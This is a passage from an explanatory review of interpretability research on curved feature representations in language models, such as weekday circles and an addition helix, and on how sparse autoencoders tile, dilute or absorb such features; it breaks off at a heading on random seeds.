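*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekdays by fitting a closed curve through the average activation for each day. It confirms that the shortest closed path through the seven averages follows calendar order, so the order is present in the full activation space as well as in a two-dimensional plot. The experiments steer activations both along the curve and to points at other distances from its centre, and the paper, as its title indicates, favours spokes over a ring. If that is right, the weekdays may be closer to seven directions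 in a meaningful order than to one continuous variable.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Separate atoms are a less attractive explanation for addition, because a model with an unrelated atom for every number from 0 to 99 would have to learn 10,000 separate sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied these sums in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They modelled the activation for a number a as

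$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The brackets contain nine numbers, which the fitted matrix C turns into a vector in activation space. The entry a by itself would give a straight line. Each period T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit. The position on the period-2 circle gives whether a number is even, and this needs only one direction because whole numbers land on just two opposite points.

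A model with such dials can add by adding angles. On the period-10 dial, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2. On the period-100 dial, 25.2 and 18 degrees make 43.2, the position of 12. Researchers had earlier found this method, the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained only on modular addition. Adding the two vectors wouldn't do the same thing, because the coordinates of a combined angle contain products:

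$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with either the true activation for the right number or a simplified version of it. The table shows how much each simplified version raised the right answer's score in GPT-J, as a percentage of the increase produced by the true activation, with each measured at its best layer. A value above 100 means the simplified version raised the score more than the true activation did.

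| Task | Helix | Dials without the line | Nine main directions of variation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| a modulo 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect, and the dials alone recovered nearly as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so addition depends on something in those dimensions. The evidence for the helix is weaker for division, multiplication and the small equation, where the nine main directions of variation outperformed it. These tasks probably use further structure in the activations.

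In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers' helices to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLP blocks multiply the coordinates, so the evidence that the model uses a helix is stronger than the evidence for each step of the Clock algorithm.

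The size of a number also has an approximate direction, and a model could in principle add using only that direction. Preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it did, because the direction is noisy. This is awkward for the strong form because a probe for size would succeed and seem to confirm another direction, even though the model did most of its adding by other means.

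### Curves for age, temperature and colour

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar shapes in ordinary quantities. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "They are 40 years old", varied the number, and examined the activations at layer 19. Similar ages lay close together along a path, as did similar temperatures. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, but admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that the activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

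The paper's overview lists the shapes for age and temperature as lines and the shape for days as a circle. "Line" presumably means a path with two ends, since the paper describes the shapes in general as curved. The curvature matters because a perfectly straight path would be an ordinary one-dimensional atom.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Bhalla and colleagues divided each quantity into 5 to 10 ranges, averaged the activations in each, and steered a prompt's activations from one average to the next in small steps. For temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" and "cold" to "hot" and "burning" changed smoothly and predictably along the path. This shows that the model uses something that varies along the path, but a straight line between the endpoints might have worked just as well.

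*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a fitted curve with steering in a straight line, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along the curve moved the model's probability from each day to the next, whereas steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. The worked example suggests why, since a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the circle's centre, where no day's direction gives a reading above 0.22.

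In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found much the same for a quantity that doesn't repeat, the mean of a distribution of numbers, which they varied between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line gave the model's predictions the wrong spread. Steering along the curve kept them much closer to the intended distribution, so in both studies the curve's shape affects what the model does.

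### What Olah's definition allows

Olah discussed the weekday circle in Anthropic's July 2024 update. A circle can meet both of his conditions for mathematical linearity, addition and scaling, if every point on it lies on a ray from zero. Moving out along a ray changes the intensity, and moving around the circle changes the meaning. The cone in GPT-2 and Mistral's use of the angle both fit this description.

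On this view, a circular feature is something like an infinite family of one-dimensional features. A probe for one fixed property, such as whether the day is Monday, will still find a direction, so the Othello result and others like it still hold. Engels and colleagues accept this, writing that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

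Lying in a subspace is a weak requirement by itself, since the whole activation space is a subspace that contains every activation. Olah's two conditions give his definition its content. The helix can satisfy them formally. Scaling the vector for a number also scales its circular components, so the result never coincides with the vector for another number, and each number has its own ray. But it's unclear whether a longer vector means a more intense 7, and hard to say what a more intense 7 would be. The curves for age, temperature and colour can meet the conditions in the same way.

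The reply covers every case so far, but only by giving up the claim that each feature has a single direction. The helix is the best evidence against that claim, because the experiments show that GPT-J uses it and that its linear part contributes little. The weekday circle is also good evidence, unless the seven-spoke account is right.

### Onions in small recurrent networks

One known case does not fit Olah's definition either. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a single vector. Networks with 128 or more dimensions did the task perfectly, while those with 48 dimensions got 95% of the sequences right and those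 with 64 got 97%.

A separate direction for every symbol in every position would take 9 × 30 = 270 directions. The smallest networks instead use one direction per symbol and mark its position by the size of its weight. If the first symbol gets a weight of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, the sequence B, A, B is stored as 1.01 × B + 0.1 × A. B has the larger coefficient, so the network outputs B. That output becomes the next input, so the network can subtract 1 × B, leaving 0.1 × A + 0.01 × B. A now has the larger coefficient, and once the network has output and subtracted it, only the last B remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

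No direction corresponds to "the third symbol" here. The reading along B is 1.01, which mixes the first position with the third, and separating them requires looking at the digits. The researchers reached this explanation after testing two linear ones. In each case they edited the stored vector to replace a symbol and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The table gives the percentage of successful edits by number of dimensions.

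| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| An onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

These edits show that the model uses the onion representation, since they change the output as expected if the onion account is right. When the researchers fixed the scaling in advance instead of learning it, accuracy fell to 21%.

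The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that the small networks lack such subspaces. The failure of the linear edits on the small networks is equally important evidence. The search for subspaces worked on networks just as small that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, so its failure here is less likely to be due to network size. Probes trained to read the whole sequence at once, including probes with a hidden layer, also failed on the 64-dimensional networks.

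The onion representation satisfies Olah's condition on addition, since the stored vector is a sum. It violates his condition on scaling, because a shorter B vector means a B in a later position, whereas under Olah's definition it should mean a weaker B. Csordás and colleagues therefore quote his remark about going back to the drawing board.

It is less clear how much of a problem this is for language models. An onion works only when a network must retrieve its memories in a fixed order, and networks with enough capacity learned separate subspaces instead. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models also have too little capacity for everything they represent, but they didn't look for onions in transformers. Their result refutes the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, but is only weak evidence about the language models studied with sparse autoencoders.

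### Are the repairs epicycles?

In the discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith predicted that someone might fit the weekday circle into the hypothesis "by adding a lot of epicycles". Epicycles were extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models of planetary motion to fit what they observed. Calling a repair an epicycle implies that it only protects the theory from contrary evidence. Smith also called it "a common move" to rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature".

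The charge doesn't fit Olah's version very well, because that version excludes onion representations, and researchers found one in a small network within weeks of his update. The multi-dimensional form of superposition that Engels and colleagues propose is also stricter than the original in one respect. It requires features that can't be reduced further, in subspaces that barely overlap, whereas under the original a circle could be described as any two directions that span it.

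Elhage and colleagues had already promised in 2022 to extend their definition to multi-dimensional features, so the idea wasn't purely a response to the circles. By Olah's account, they never published the planned appendix. He also suggested testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The plots of early and late times in Mistral are this kind of evidence.

The charge is fairer against a defender who keeps one-dimensional atoms and adds another for every point on a curve. Enough atoms can approximate any curve, but this doesn't explain why the points are in order, why one rotation moves every day forward, or why GPT-J can add with nine numbers. Separate atoms may still turn out to describe the weekdays better, though experiments on what models do at points between the days would have to show that.

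Olah's broader definition would change the catalogue of features quite a lot, because each entry would need a shape, a number of dimensions, and an account of what each position on the shape means, instead of just a direction and a label. Smith noted the definition in his original post and thought it changed little in his argument.

No one knows how many concepts need more than one direction. In the comments under Mendel's post, a researcher who had looked through about 2,000 groups of atoms in Mistral 7B reported that only days and months seemed clearly interesting, but added that the methods might have been too limited to find more. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but they started from concepts they expected to vary continuously. A few exceptions, such as the circles for days and months, do little to weaken the version of the strong feature hypothesis that covers only the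 vast majority of features. That version would be much less plausible if most of the quantities a model represents lie on curves.

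## How sparse autoencoders split curved representations

A sparse autoencoder has to describe every activation as a sum of a few directions. When the activations for a concept lie on a curve, the autoencoder can either learn directions that span the flat space containing the curve or approximate the curve piece by piece. Training often produces the piecewise approximation, and the example of a circle shows why.

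### Tiling a circle

Suppose an autoencoder has n atoms spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and may use only one at a time. The hardest points to rebuild lie halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/n from each. The best the autoencoder can do there is to use one of the two atoms at strength cos(π/n), which leaves an error of

$$\text{worst error} = \sin\frac{\pi}{n}$$

The error keeps falling as atoms are added, from 0.43 with 7 to 0.063 with 50 and 0.006 with 500, although the only variable is the position on the circle. Anyone who counted each atom as a feature would conclude that the largest dictionary contained 493 features missing from the smallest.

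The autoencoder needs far fewer atoms if two can be active at once. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them and is a sum of positive amounts of both. Two atoms would be enough if their coefficients could be negative, but ReLU prevents that.

Training may still produce more than three atoms, because the sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the active atoms. That sum averages 1.65 around the circle with three atoms, 1.07 with seven, and almost exactly 1 with fifty, so extra atoms lower the loss even though three already reconstruct the circle perfectly. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of entries has a different reason to add atoms. If there are enough of them that a single atom approximates each point on the circle well, the second entry can represent something else in the activation.

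Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as they added atoms, and it levelled off after the autoencoders were using dozens of them to represent the circle. Researchers call this use of many atoms tiling, since each atom covers its own stretch of the curve.

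### Capture, shattering and dilution

A real activation represents many things at once. Bhalla and colleagues model it as a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \text{ a point on manifold } \mathcal{M}_i$$

S is the small set of manifolds present in a given input. For example, the activation for a hot Tuesday might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the circle of days. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the equation becomes the familiar sum of atoms, so directions are a special case. The researchers call this an additive mixture of manifolds and present it as a case they can analyse precisely, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

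Under one definition, an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. The number of atoms in the group can't exceed the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so its limit is two atoms, even though a single angle specifies each point on it.

They also prove that an idealised decoder will capture a manifold if the dictionary contains k atoms that exactly span the manifold's k-dimensional space, no two atoms in the dictionary overlap by as much as 1/(2k − 1), and the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold well. The overlap limit is a third for a circle and a fifth for a shape that spans three dimensions. The decoder's error is proportional to the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

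The first condition assumes that training finds the right atoms, which is much of what one would like to know. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a search that picks atoms one by one and can use negative amounts. A ReLU encoder can't use negative amounts, so it needs three atoms for a circle centred on zero, and any three directions in a plane include two that overlap by at least a half. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even the simplest exact solution available to an ordinary autoencoder. It is better read as a description of ideal capture than as a reason to expect it.

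Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

| Regime | Atoms used for the whole manifold | Atoms active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the space around it has dimensions | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many, each with its own patch | One or very few |
| Dilution | Many, often around ten times the number of dimensions | Several, most of them shared with nearby points |

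The researchers tested this on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including line segments, circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms on these sums and varied the number of active atoms from 3 to 25. They then measured how much of each shape's contribution could be rebuilt from about as many atoms as the shape has dimensions.

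The autoencoders recovered the shapes best with about four active atoms. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when fewer were active, and when many more were active, several redundant atoms responded at each point and diluted the shapes. Four is surprisingly few, because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so full coordinates for four of them would take about ten active atoms. Even the best of these autoencoders therefore probably captured the shapes only in part.

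A follow-up paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading with a similar test. It compared an ordinary autoencoder with block-sparse featurizers, which group the atoms into blocks of several directions and limit how many blocks are active. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.53 at recovering individual shapes, even though it could use whichever atoms fitted best. The block-sparse methods scored between 0.93 and 0.97.

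The researchers attribute the splitting to the sparsity constraint. An ordinary autoencoder needs three active atoms to give full coordinates on a three-dimensional shape, but only one to approximate the patch where the current point lies. When the constraint is tight, it does better to learn a separate atom for every patch. In the block-sparse methods, a block counts the same toward the constraint however many of its directions are in use, so splitting has no advantage. Both methods used the same data, so the splitting in this test came from the ordinary autoencoder's assumptions. However, the data suited the block-sparse methods because the researchers had built it out of low-dimensional shapes.

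### What trained autoencoders do

Bhalla and colleagues next trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and focused on those that explained at least about 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. Each manifold's reconstruction kept improving as the researchers included more atoms, well past the number of dimensions the manifold needed. They concluded that trained autoencoders are usually in the dilution regime.

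In most of the autoencoders, some atoms for calendar years responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Different atoms covered different days of the week. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, gives the example of temperature, where an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other.

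Both labels are easy to understand, and both atoms would score well on interpretability. But neither label shows that the two atoms are parts of one ordered quantity, with other atoms between them. Tiling can therefore make the strong feature hypothesis look confirmed where it is false, because a researcher finds atoms with clear meanings, but none of them is the variable the model computes with.

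A more detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. A linear probe still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, which would normally suggest a single direction.

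Their dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, had ten million atoms and used ten of them for this curve. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten closely reconstructed the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the atoms. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the part for another count, this changed whether the model broke the line.

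This splitting is quite mild, with ten atoms for six dimensions, and the atoms led the researchers to the curve. But they made the computation harder to explain, because every step became a large number of interactions between pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". One step was much simpler to describe in terms of curves. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line's width, so that the two match when the end of the line is near.

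In this case they consider the atoms and the curve to be equivalent descriptions. Fel and colleagues go further and treat the pieces as an artefact of the autoencoder. Their example is a family of neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that detect curved lines, each at its own range of angles. Autoencoder atoms divide the angles more finely, whereas one block covers all 360 degrees. The block is a tidier description, but the neurons are part of the network and also divide up the angles, so at least some of the splitting existed before anyone trained an autoencoder.

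### Whether larger dictionaries find more features

Tiling could also take atoms away from other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how to distribute N atoms. If feature i is present on a share p_i of inputs, and giving it n_i atoms leaves a loss of L_i(n_i), the total to minimise is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A feature that is either present or absent needs one atom, and a second does not reduce the loss further. If all features are like this, an autoencoder with N atoms learns the N most common ones. A curve can keep benefiting from more atoms, with each covering a smaller piece of it. If the curve is common enough, dividing it slightly more finely can reduce the total loss by more than adding a rare feature would.

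How bad this gets depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i to the power −(1 + α), and let the loss on each feature fall as n to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found keeps pace with the number of atoms. If β is smaller, tiling always has a little more to offer, and the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

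With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. A single curve can cause this effect. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a curve, and an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found 3 million features because the other 97 million atoms all represented that curve.

If something like this happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, it might also help explain why the largest dictionary lacked atoms for so many London boroughs. But Michaud and colleagues also found evidence against it. In their worst cases, every point was the same distance from zero. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis. Distance does seem to vary in real models, since the weekday circles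 in GPT-2 and Mistral look more like cones.

The encoder may explain this. To tile a curve, each atom must be active only near its own patch, which a ReLU encoder can arrange by subtracting a threshold from a point's projection onto the atom. But a point at distance 2 from the origin and 60 degrees from the atom has the same projection as a point at distance 1 exactly along it, so no threshold separates the two. An encoder that keeps only the k largest projections might continue to tile, because a point's distance from the origin doesn't change which projections are largest. Michaud and colleagues tested only encoders with thresholds.

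They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found few of the nearly parallel atoms that fine tiling should produce. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 atoms that overlapped with their nearest neighbour by more than 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours were all dead. This test can detect 50 atoms spaced evenly around a circle, where neighbours overlap by 0.99, but not seven, where they overlap by 0.62. The result is therefore decent evidence against runaway tiling but little evidence about the coarser tiling found in Llama.

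The character-count atoms support the same conclusion, since Gurnee and colleagues found them in dictionaries of different sizes, although some of the atoms split further by line width. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most curves. For now, runaway tiling looks possible but not especially likely. Even mild tiling makes the number of atoms a poor estimate of the number of features.

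### Recovering shapes from groups of atoms

If a dictionary splits a curve across several atoms, a researcher might be able to find those atoms and reconstruct the curve. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method will miss many shapes, because atoms that capture a shape compactly can be at right angles to one another, and atoms at opposite ends of a tiled curve can point in quite different directions.

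They group atoms by when they are active instead. For each input, s_i is +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to the pattern of active atoms:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number h_i accounts for how often atom i is active overall. J_ij is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other once all the remaining atoms are known. Accounting for the remaining atoms is useful because two atoms can be active together only because each tends to be active with a third, such as an atom for a shared topic.

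J should be positive between atoms that capture a manifold together and negative between atoms that shatter it. If each day of the week has its own atom, the Monday atom is almost never active with the Thursday atom, and this exclusion is a sign that they belong together. The method therefore groups atoms with strong connections of either sign, then checks that each group's activity has only a few dimensions.

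On the artificial data, the method recovered the original shapes even from autoencoders that had not captured them. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. It also found one they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers then compared five ways of measuring whether atoms belong together. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often one atom is active given another separated days, colours and temperature most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison was small, with only three atoms per concept.

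The method works worst in the regime where trained autoencoders usually are. In a diluted manifold, some pairs of atoms are active together and others exclude each other, so no clear pattern identifies the group. Atoms that take part in several manifolds make the groups even harder to separate. Exclusion doesn't prove there is a curve either, since unrelated categories such as dog breeds also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire says it is developing architectures to find manifolds directly.

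The success of grouping can also support the case for separate atoms. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) gave the 366 dates of a leap year to a Google model that turns each text into one vector. They picked out twelve atoms related to months and plotted only how active these were on each date, ignoring the atoms' directions. The plot still showed the shape formed by the original vectors. A similar plot using eight atoms did the same for 374 colours. In their view, curved shapes are compatible with a theory in which every feature has one direction, because the shape can come entirely from how strongly each feature is present.

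The two accounts are compatible, but a curve that an autoencoder has tiled would produce the same plots, so the plots don't show which account is closer to what the model uses in its computation. Peng and colleagues also chose the atoms by inspecting them, so it is unclear how often such a small set would be enough.

### Whether geometry explains earlier disappointments

Bhalla and colleagues claim that manifolds explain several well-known problems with sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained on the same data contain different atoms because atoms can tile a curve in many equally good ways. Automatic labels for single atoms are often poor because the meaning belongs to the group of atoms. Steering with a single atom is unreliable because it pushes the activation off the manifold.

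On the circle of days, steering by adding the Monday atom cannot turn Thursday into Monday, because the Thursday part also has to be removed. Adding the atom at strength 1 to a Thursday activation gives (0.10, 0.43), which is exactly halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle and less than half as far from the centre as any day. At strength 3, the result is within 12 degrees of Monday but more than twice as far from the centre as any day.

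This is convincing for concepts on curves, but mostly untested as a general account of the disappointments. A good test would be whether atoms belonging to manifolds steer worse or get poorer labels than other atoms, or whether the problems disappear when researchers work with groups of atoms. The closest evidence is a comparison of different autoencoders, whose atoms matched poorly but whose positions along a given manifold agreed well. That supports the first explanation for the manifolds chosen for the comparison. How much of a whole dictionary it covers depends on how many atoms belong to manifolds, which nobody has measured.

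They argue more broadly that good reconstruction must preserve the shape. If the sum of the atoms is close to the original activation, it lies close to the same curve, and the curve disappears only when someone reads the atoms one at a time. This holds for the parts of an activation that the autoencoder reconstructs well. But the autoencoders they studied left up to about 15% of the variance unexplained, and a manifold that contributes little to the total variance could be lost in that remainder. If tiling also crowds out rare features, as it did in the simulation, those features never get an atom, and no method of grouping atoms can recover them.

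## Whether there is one correct set of features

One prediction is that good dictionaries will converge on one true list of features, whatever their width or starting point. This fails where atoms tile a curve, and Smith gives an example in which it can also fail even though every feature has its own direction.

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six perpendicular directions, one each for red, green, blue, circle, triangle and square. The activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction, each at strength 1. A dictionary could contain these six directions, or nine atoms, one for each combination of colour and shape. The blue-square activation has length √2, so a blue-square atom of length 1 needs a strength of about 1.41 to reproduce it.

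| Dictionary | Atoms | Active for a blue square | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One atom per combination | 9 | 1 | √2 = 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but training favours the nine combinations, whether it penalises the number of active atoms or their total strength. That list is longer and less informative, because its labels don't show that blue squares and blue circles share a property the model represents separately. It also generalises less well. If the training data contain no green triangles, the six directions can still represent one, but the eight atoms learned from the other combinations can't, because each would add another colour or shape.

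At the extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every data point. It would reconstruct each data point perfectly with a single active atom but explain nothing, an observation Smith credits to Leo Gao's work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI. Smith compares cataloguing ever more features to the thinking of Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who remembers everything he sees but can't think in abstractions. Funes gives every whole number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

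### What larger dictionaries add

Atoms in trained dictionaries become more specific as the dictionaries get wider, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single atom for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting alone does little to undermine the idea of one correct set of features, because dictionaries of different widths could be describing the same features in more or less detail.

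In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, and inserted atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the atom added new information. If it got worse, the atom duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary.

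Atoms that had no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In the dictionary with 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close match among the 768 atoms of the smallest dictionary. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as someone who believes in one correct set of features would expect.

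Other atoms in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary atoms at once, as a blue-square atom resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues broke such atoms down by training a second autoencoder on the atoms' directions instead of on activations. It had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E, and the one for rugby into sports, Ireland, sports leagues and words starting with R. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

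This is good evidence that the atoms of a wide dictionary can be divided, but weaker evidence that the parts are the model's real units, because the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. The rest may include what is specific to Einstein. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and a model that stores facts about both men has to distinguish them somehow. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of units exists. They suggest choosing the width that suits the task, which is sensible for someone using a dictionary as a tool but gives no natural stopping point to someone trying to list all of a model's features.

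### Atoms with unexpected exceptions

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome form of splitting, called absorption. A general atom stops responding to some of its cases because a specific atom responds to them instead.

For example, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", at right angles to each other. Whenever c is present, p is too, so the activation for "short" is p + c. Using a separate atom for each direction costs a total strength of 2. The autoencoder can instead mix an amount δ of the general direction into the specific atom, and make the general atom respond less to "short":

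$$\text{general atom: } (1-\delta)\,p, \qquad \text{specific atom: } c + \delta p$$

These contributions add up to p + c for any δ between 0 and 1, so the reconstruction stays perfect. The total strength is 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ = 1 and the general atom isn't active on "short". This version of the argument lets the specific atom become longer than 1. If its length must stay at 1, the total falls to 1.41, the same reduction as with the coloured shapes.

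In a small test with four artificial features at right angles to each other, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed version. In both cases the features had directions and were sparse, as the hypothesis requires.

The researchers looked for absorption in a small real model, Gemma 2 2B, using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes for the 26 letters and compared each probe with the most similar atom in published dictionaries. No dictionary did as well as the probes. One had an atom for words starting with S that scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. This atom wasn't active on "short", although the model could spell that word. An atom for variants of "short" was active instead.

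That atom's direction had a component along the probe for S only about a fifth as large as the general atom's, but the atom was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other atom. After the researchers removed the component along the probe, switching the atom off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter S that the dictionary had encoded in the "short" atom.

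Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is a particular problem for safety work. An atom that seems to detect deception could miss some kinds of deception because narrower atoms have absorbed them, and reading the passages where the deception atom is active wouldn't reveal the gap.

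### Too few active atoms

Absorption occurs only when one feature depends on another. Ordinary correlations can also produce wrong atoms if the autoencoder has the wrong sparsity, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Sparse but Wrong*. They made artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 present in each activation. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every atom mixed correlated features together. At an L0 of 18, some atoms were also mixed, but many were still correct.

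The mixed atoms reconstruct the data better than the true features do when L0 is too low. With an L0 of 5, their error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Five correct atoms can describe only five of the features present, but a mixed atom can also add a bit of whatever usually accompanies its main feature. It can also subtract features that rarely occur with the main one, so an atom for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

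In a smaller test, the researchers started training from the correct dictionary, but with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved away from that dictionary. They also proved that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small changes to it lower the error. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the true dictionary.

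The same experiments also offer some support for the hypothesis. When L0 is right, these dictionaries converge on the true set, which Smith hadn't seen happen. The atoms also overlap least at the true L0, so researchers can look for the L0 with the least overlap in real models. For Gemma 2 2B, the L0 suggested by this kind of measurement was also the one at which probes limited to a few atoms performed best. By that standard, most commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low.

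This could be the first sign that a real model has a correct setting, but a language model may only have a setting that works best as a compromise. Setting L0 correctly might also reduce absorption. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the autoencoder used an average of two active atoms for data that contained 2.14 features, so part of the absorption there may come from a slightly low L0. A low L0 doesn't explain the absorption in their main example, because the penalty on total strength rewards absorption directly.

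### Different random seeds

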